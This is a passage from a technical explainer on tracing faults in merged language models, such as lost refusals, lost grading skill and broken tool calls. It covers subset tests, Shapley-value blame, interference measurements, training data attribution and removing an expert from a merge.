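| Starting checkpoint | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Grading expert | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal-weight average | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| Refusal expert trained on less data | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Equal-weight average with that expert | 10.5% | 58.8% |

The averaged model recovered 88% of the refusal expert's gain but only 16% of the grading expert's. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this gap to the sizes of the two updates, since the refusal update was four to five times as long as the grading update in every layer. The updates were almost at right angles, so they did not simply oppose each other.

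For plain averaging, their follow-up experiment counts against that explanation. They retrained the refusal expert on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which made large changes to its weights roughly 40 times rarer, but the new averaged model graded even fewer prompts correctly. Half of the grading update may be too little for accurate grading, regardless of what else is in the merge. Adding half of that update to the starting checkpoint, without the refusal expert, would test this.

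### When no single expert is responsible

Leave-one-out tests can fail when two experts cause the same fault. As an invented example, suppose a starting checkpoint's logit for refusing a harmful request is 2 higher than its logit for complying. The merge adds three task vectors with coefficients of 1, and their effects on this margin add up. The translation update has no effect. The mathematics and code updates each lower the margin by 3 in one version of the example and by 1.5 in the other. The model complies when the margin is negative.

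| Experts in the merge | Margin if each lowers it by 3 | Margin if each lowers it by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematics | −1 | 0.5 |
| Code | −1 | 0.5 |
| Translation | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematics and code | −4 | −1 |
| Mathematics and translation | −1 | 0.5 |
| Code and translation | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | −4 | −1 |

When each update lowers the margin by 3, removing any one expert leaves the model compliant, so a developer who tried only single removals would conclude that no expert was responsible. Removing the mathematics and code experts together restores the refusal, and running either one alone reveals its fault.

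When each update lowers the margin by 1.5, the results reverse. Every expert refuses on its own, but the merged model complies, and removing either the mathematics or the code expert restores refusal. Developers therefore need to test each expert alone and also test the merge with each expert removed.

Testing every combination of N experts means evaluating 2^N − 1 models, which is 63 for six experts and 4,095 for twelve. At the rate Jeong and colleagues measured for a 9-billion-parameter model, 63 evaluations would take about nine GPU-hours and 4,095 about 590. A fault that shows up on a few dozen prompts takes less compute to trace. Developers with six experts can also start with just 27 tests: six of each expert alone, six of the merge without one expert, and 15 of the merge without a pair.

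*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports part of such a test on three public models based on Llama-3-8B. The table gives each model's percentage of harmful responses on a safety benchmark and its accuracy on school mathematics.

| Models merged | Harmful, task arithmetic | Harmful, Model Stock | Mathematics, task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model alone | 21.50 | 21.50 | 81.05 |
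| Mathematics model alone | 42.00 | 42.00 | 79.00 |
| Code model alone | 61.25 | 61.25 | – |
| Instruction and mathematics | 26.50 | 36.00 | 54.59 |
| Instruction and code | 38.00 | 17.25 | – |
| All three | 32.00 | 23.25 | 13.12 |

Which expert appears responsible for a fault depends on the merging method. Removing the code model makes the merge safer under task arithmetic but less safe under Model Stock, where removing the mathematics model makes it safer. The instruction and mathematics models each solve about 80% of the mathematics problems. Their merge solves 55%, and adding the code model reduces this to 13%. The drop could come from interference by the code update, or the three updates together may have moved the model too far. The researchers tuned the merges by grid search, so differences in settings may also have contributed.

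The repair estimates how much each weight matters to each model from the weight's value and the gradient of the loss. It keeps an expert's change to a weight only if the weight matters in both the expert and the starting checkpoint and was not also selected for another expert. On the three-model merge, this reduced the rate of harmful responses to 20.75%, compared with 41.25% for TIES, and kept the mathematics score at 52.39%, compared with 53.01% for TIES.

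### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a payoff among partners, can turn tests on subsets into a share of the blame for each expert. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains it in terms of the order in which models join a group. Each model gets credit for the change that occurs when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. If v(S) measures the fault in a merge of the subset S, the share of expert i among N experts is

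φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The shares add up to the change in the fault between the starting checkpoint and the full merge. Experts with interchangeable effects get equal shares, and an expert that never changes the result gets none. Before calculating v, developers have to decide whether the other experts' coefficients stay fixed or rise when an expert is absent, because the choice can change the shares.

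In the invented example, let v be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. When the mathematics and code updates each lower the margin by 3, whichever is added first causes the fault. When each lowers it by 1.5, the fault appears when the second of them is added. In both cases, the Shapley value assigns half of the blame to mathematics, half to code and none to translation. A developer therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether removing one expert is enough, but can tell from the table of subsets.

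Six experts can be added in 720 orders, but calculating their Shapley values requires only the 63 merges and the starting checkpoint. For larger groups, developers can sample orders at random. With 12 experts, 100 random orders require at most 1,101 merges instead of 4,095. The standard error of each expert's estimated share of the fault is then at most 0.05, provided that adding an expert never removes the fault. *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources* (2024) uses Shapley values to evaluate speech-recognition models in a merge and saves time by merging random subsets.

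The same calculation takes far more compute for jointly trained models. According to *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), computing exact shares for n sources of training data requires retraining on all 2^n subsets.

### What happened to tool use?

Cai and colleagues tried to explain the loss of tool use in their Qwen3-4B merges by measuring three properties of the merged update: its length, its cosine similarity to the tool-use expert's update, and its sign conflict with that update. Sign conflict is the share of the expert's update, weighted by size, in entries where the merged update has the opposite sign.

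Update length, cosine similarity and sign conflict did not consistently track tool-use scores. Among four settings of Fisher merging, those with shorter updates and higher cosine similarity scored better, but this pattern did not hold across methods. TIES had the longest update but scored about as well as the worst Fisher setting. Another Fisher setting beat DARE despite a lower cosine similarity. TIES had less sign conflict than DARE (29% compared with 33%) but did not score better. The test used only 51 tool-use questions, so each score has a standard error of up to seven points, and the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

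In the same study, the tool-use expert works well on its own, so the merge did not inherit the fault from it. Dilution does not fully explain the fault either, because the sequential merge failed even with half of that expert's update. Adding half of the tool-use update, and no other expert's, to the starting checkpoint would help to identify the cause. If the resulting model could use tools, the other experts' updates must have been interfering in the merge.

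Reading the failed responses can narrow down the fault further. Cai and colleagues compared three Fisher merges, which scored 57.9, 45.1 and 29.9 on tool use. Asked for the highest common factor of 36 and 24, the best merge called the right function correctly. The other two chose the same function and numbers, but wrote the call in a format that the scoring program could not read. The worst merge also worked out the answer, 12. The worst merge made a similar mistake on a question about a triangle. Two questions can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some of the lost score comes from broken formatting, as in some of Cohere's collisions, rather than from missing knowledge of the tools.

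### Looking for the damage inside the network

Lee and colleagues try to locate interference in particular layers by measuring how much the experts' updates disagree in each one. They divide this disagreement into two parts. The first is cancellation, in which experts change a weight in opposite directions. The second consists mostly of cases in which only one expert changes a weight, so averaging dilutes a change that may give that expert a unique skill. Their repair therefore leaves a merge unchanged if cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the disagreement.

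Lee and colleagues apply the repair only to feed-forward layers, because earlier research suggests these hold most domain knowledge. Extending it to attention layers changed the mean score by no more than 0.1 points. This result is weak evidence about where the damage is, because the repaired model stays so close to the starting checkpoint.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* measures interference in the hidden states instead of the weights. For experts A and B, the method runs one prompt through four models and computes, at each layer,

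h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0,

where h_0 is the starting checkpoint's hidden state, h_A and h_B come from models with one update each, and h_AB comes from the model with both. The result is zero if the effects of the two updates simply add up. Erasing this interaction from collapsed merges repaired none of the collapse, so the damage must come from the updates' separate effects. The invented example works the same way when each update lowers the margin by 1.5. Neither update changes the effect of the other, but together they push the model past the point where it stops refusing.

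Finding the layer where a problem began is also difficult. When the experimenter erased the interaction in an early layer, later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its size. Putting the same prompts in an instruction template made interference in the output about 20 times smaller, even though more of it arose inside the network. Developers should therefore test with prompts in the same format as users' requests.

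Choudhary and colleagues searched for the attention heads that each model needed for its task. The grading expert needed 76 of the model's 104 heads. The merge stopped relying on many of these, which were scattered throughout the network. Depending on the method, the merges still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads needed for grading, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Merging had altered the weights of the heads that remained in use, and they no longer worked for grading. Restoring one damaged layer would probably not have brought the skill back.

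Models that keep their experts separate are easier to diagnose. *RouteMark* (2025) identifies individual experts in merged image models by how a router distributes inputs among the experts. A linear merge has no router and no separate path through the network for each expert.

### Tracing a fault to training data

After finding the faulty expert, a developer may want to know which training examples caused the problem. Training data attribution estimates how a model would behave if a given example had been absent. Influence functions, a widely used method, estimate the change in the parameters from removing example z as

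(1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z),

where n is the number of training examples and H is the curvature of the training loss at the final parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, explain that this assumes a single training run that has reached a unique minimum. It has no way to separate the stages of a longer process.

A merged model breaks these assumptions, because its parameters usually minimise none of the experts' losses. A linear merge with fixed coefficients allows a partial solution. If removing an example would change expert i by Δθᵢ, it would change the merge by cᵢΔθᵢ, and an output f by approximately

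cᵢ∇f(θ_merged) · Δθᵢ.

Developers can therefore estimate Δθᵢ from the expert's own training and measure its effect in the merged model. This fails if developers would have chosen different merging coefficients without the example, or if the example was used to train the starting checkpoint, since it then affects every expert.

Estimating Δθᵢ is itself hard. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes exact methods that follow the whole training run. These methods don't require the model to have reached a minimum, but they need the parameters from every step. Bae and colleagues divide training into segments and need only a few saved checkpoints, six in their experiments. Developers who keep only each expert's final parameters can't use either approach. Estimation is harder still for experts trained by reinforcement learning, because they learn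 from responses they generated themselves. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls attribution for the reinforcement learning stage a critical gap.

Training after the merge makes a fault even harder to trace. The later updates depend on the merged model's behaviour, so properly testing the model without one expert means repeating the later training too. If one of Cohere's first-round experts had introduced a fault, all six second-round experts could have inherited it through the first merge, and leaving out any one of those six would not have removed it.

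The immediate explanation of a failure can change as training continues. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the error on questions that an early checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think got wrong. The contributions shifted at later checkpoints, most during supervised training and less during reinforcement learning. Running the failing prompts on a saved checkpoint from each stage at least shows when a fault first appeared.

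### Removing an expert

A faulty component is still easier to remove from a linear merge than from a jointly trained model. Subtracting cᵢτᵢ from the merged parameters removes expert i's update exactly, apart from rounding. Developers can then retrain that expert alone and merge it again. With joint training, they would have to repeat the whole run without the suspect data, or train the model further with no guarantee that the fault won't return.

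Removing an expert from the merge takes away its skill along with its fault, and may weaken other skills that the expert was supporting. Cai and colleagues' science and code experts, for example, seem to have supported mathematics. The remaining coefficients may need retuning, and the new merge needs a full set of tests.

Exact removal also requires the expert's files, which the developers of many public merges don't identify. It works only if merging was the last step. If the model was trained further, subtracting an expert leaves behind changes the model learned while that expert was part of it, so developers have to return to the merge and repeat the later training. T-Tech did no further training after its merge, so it could remove an expert without this retraining.
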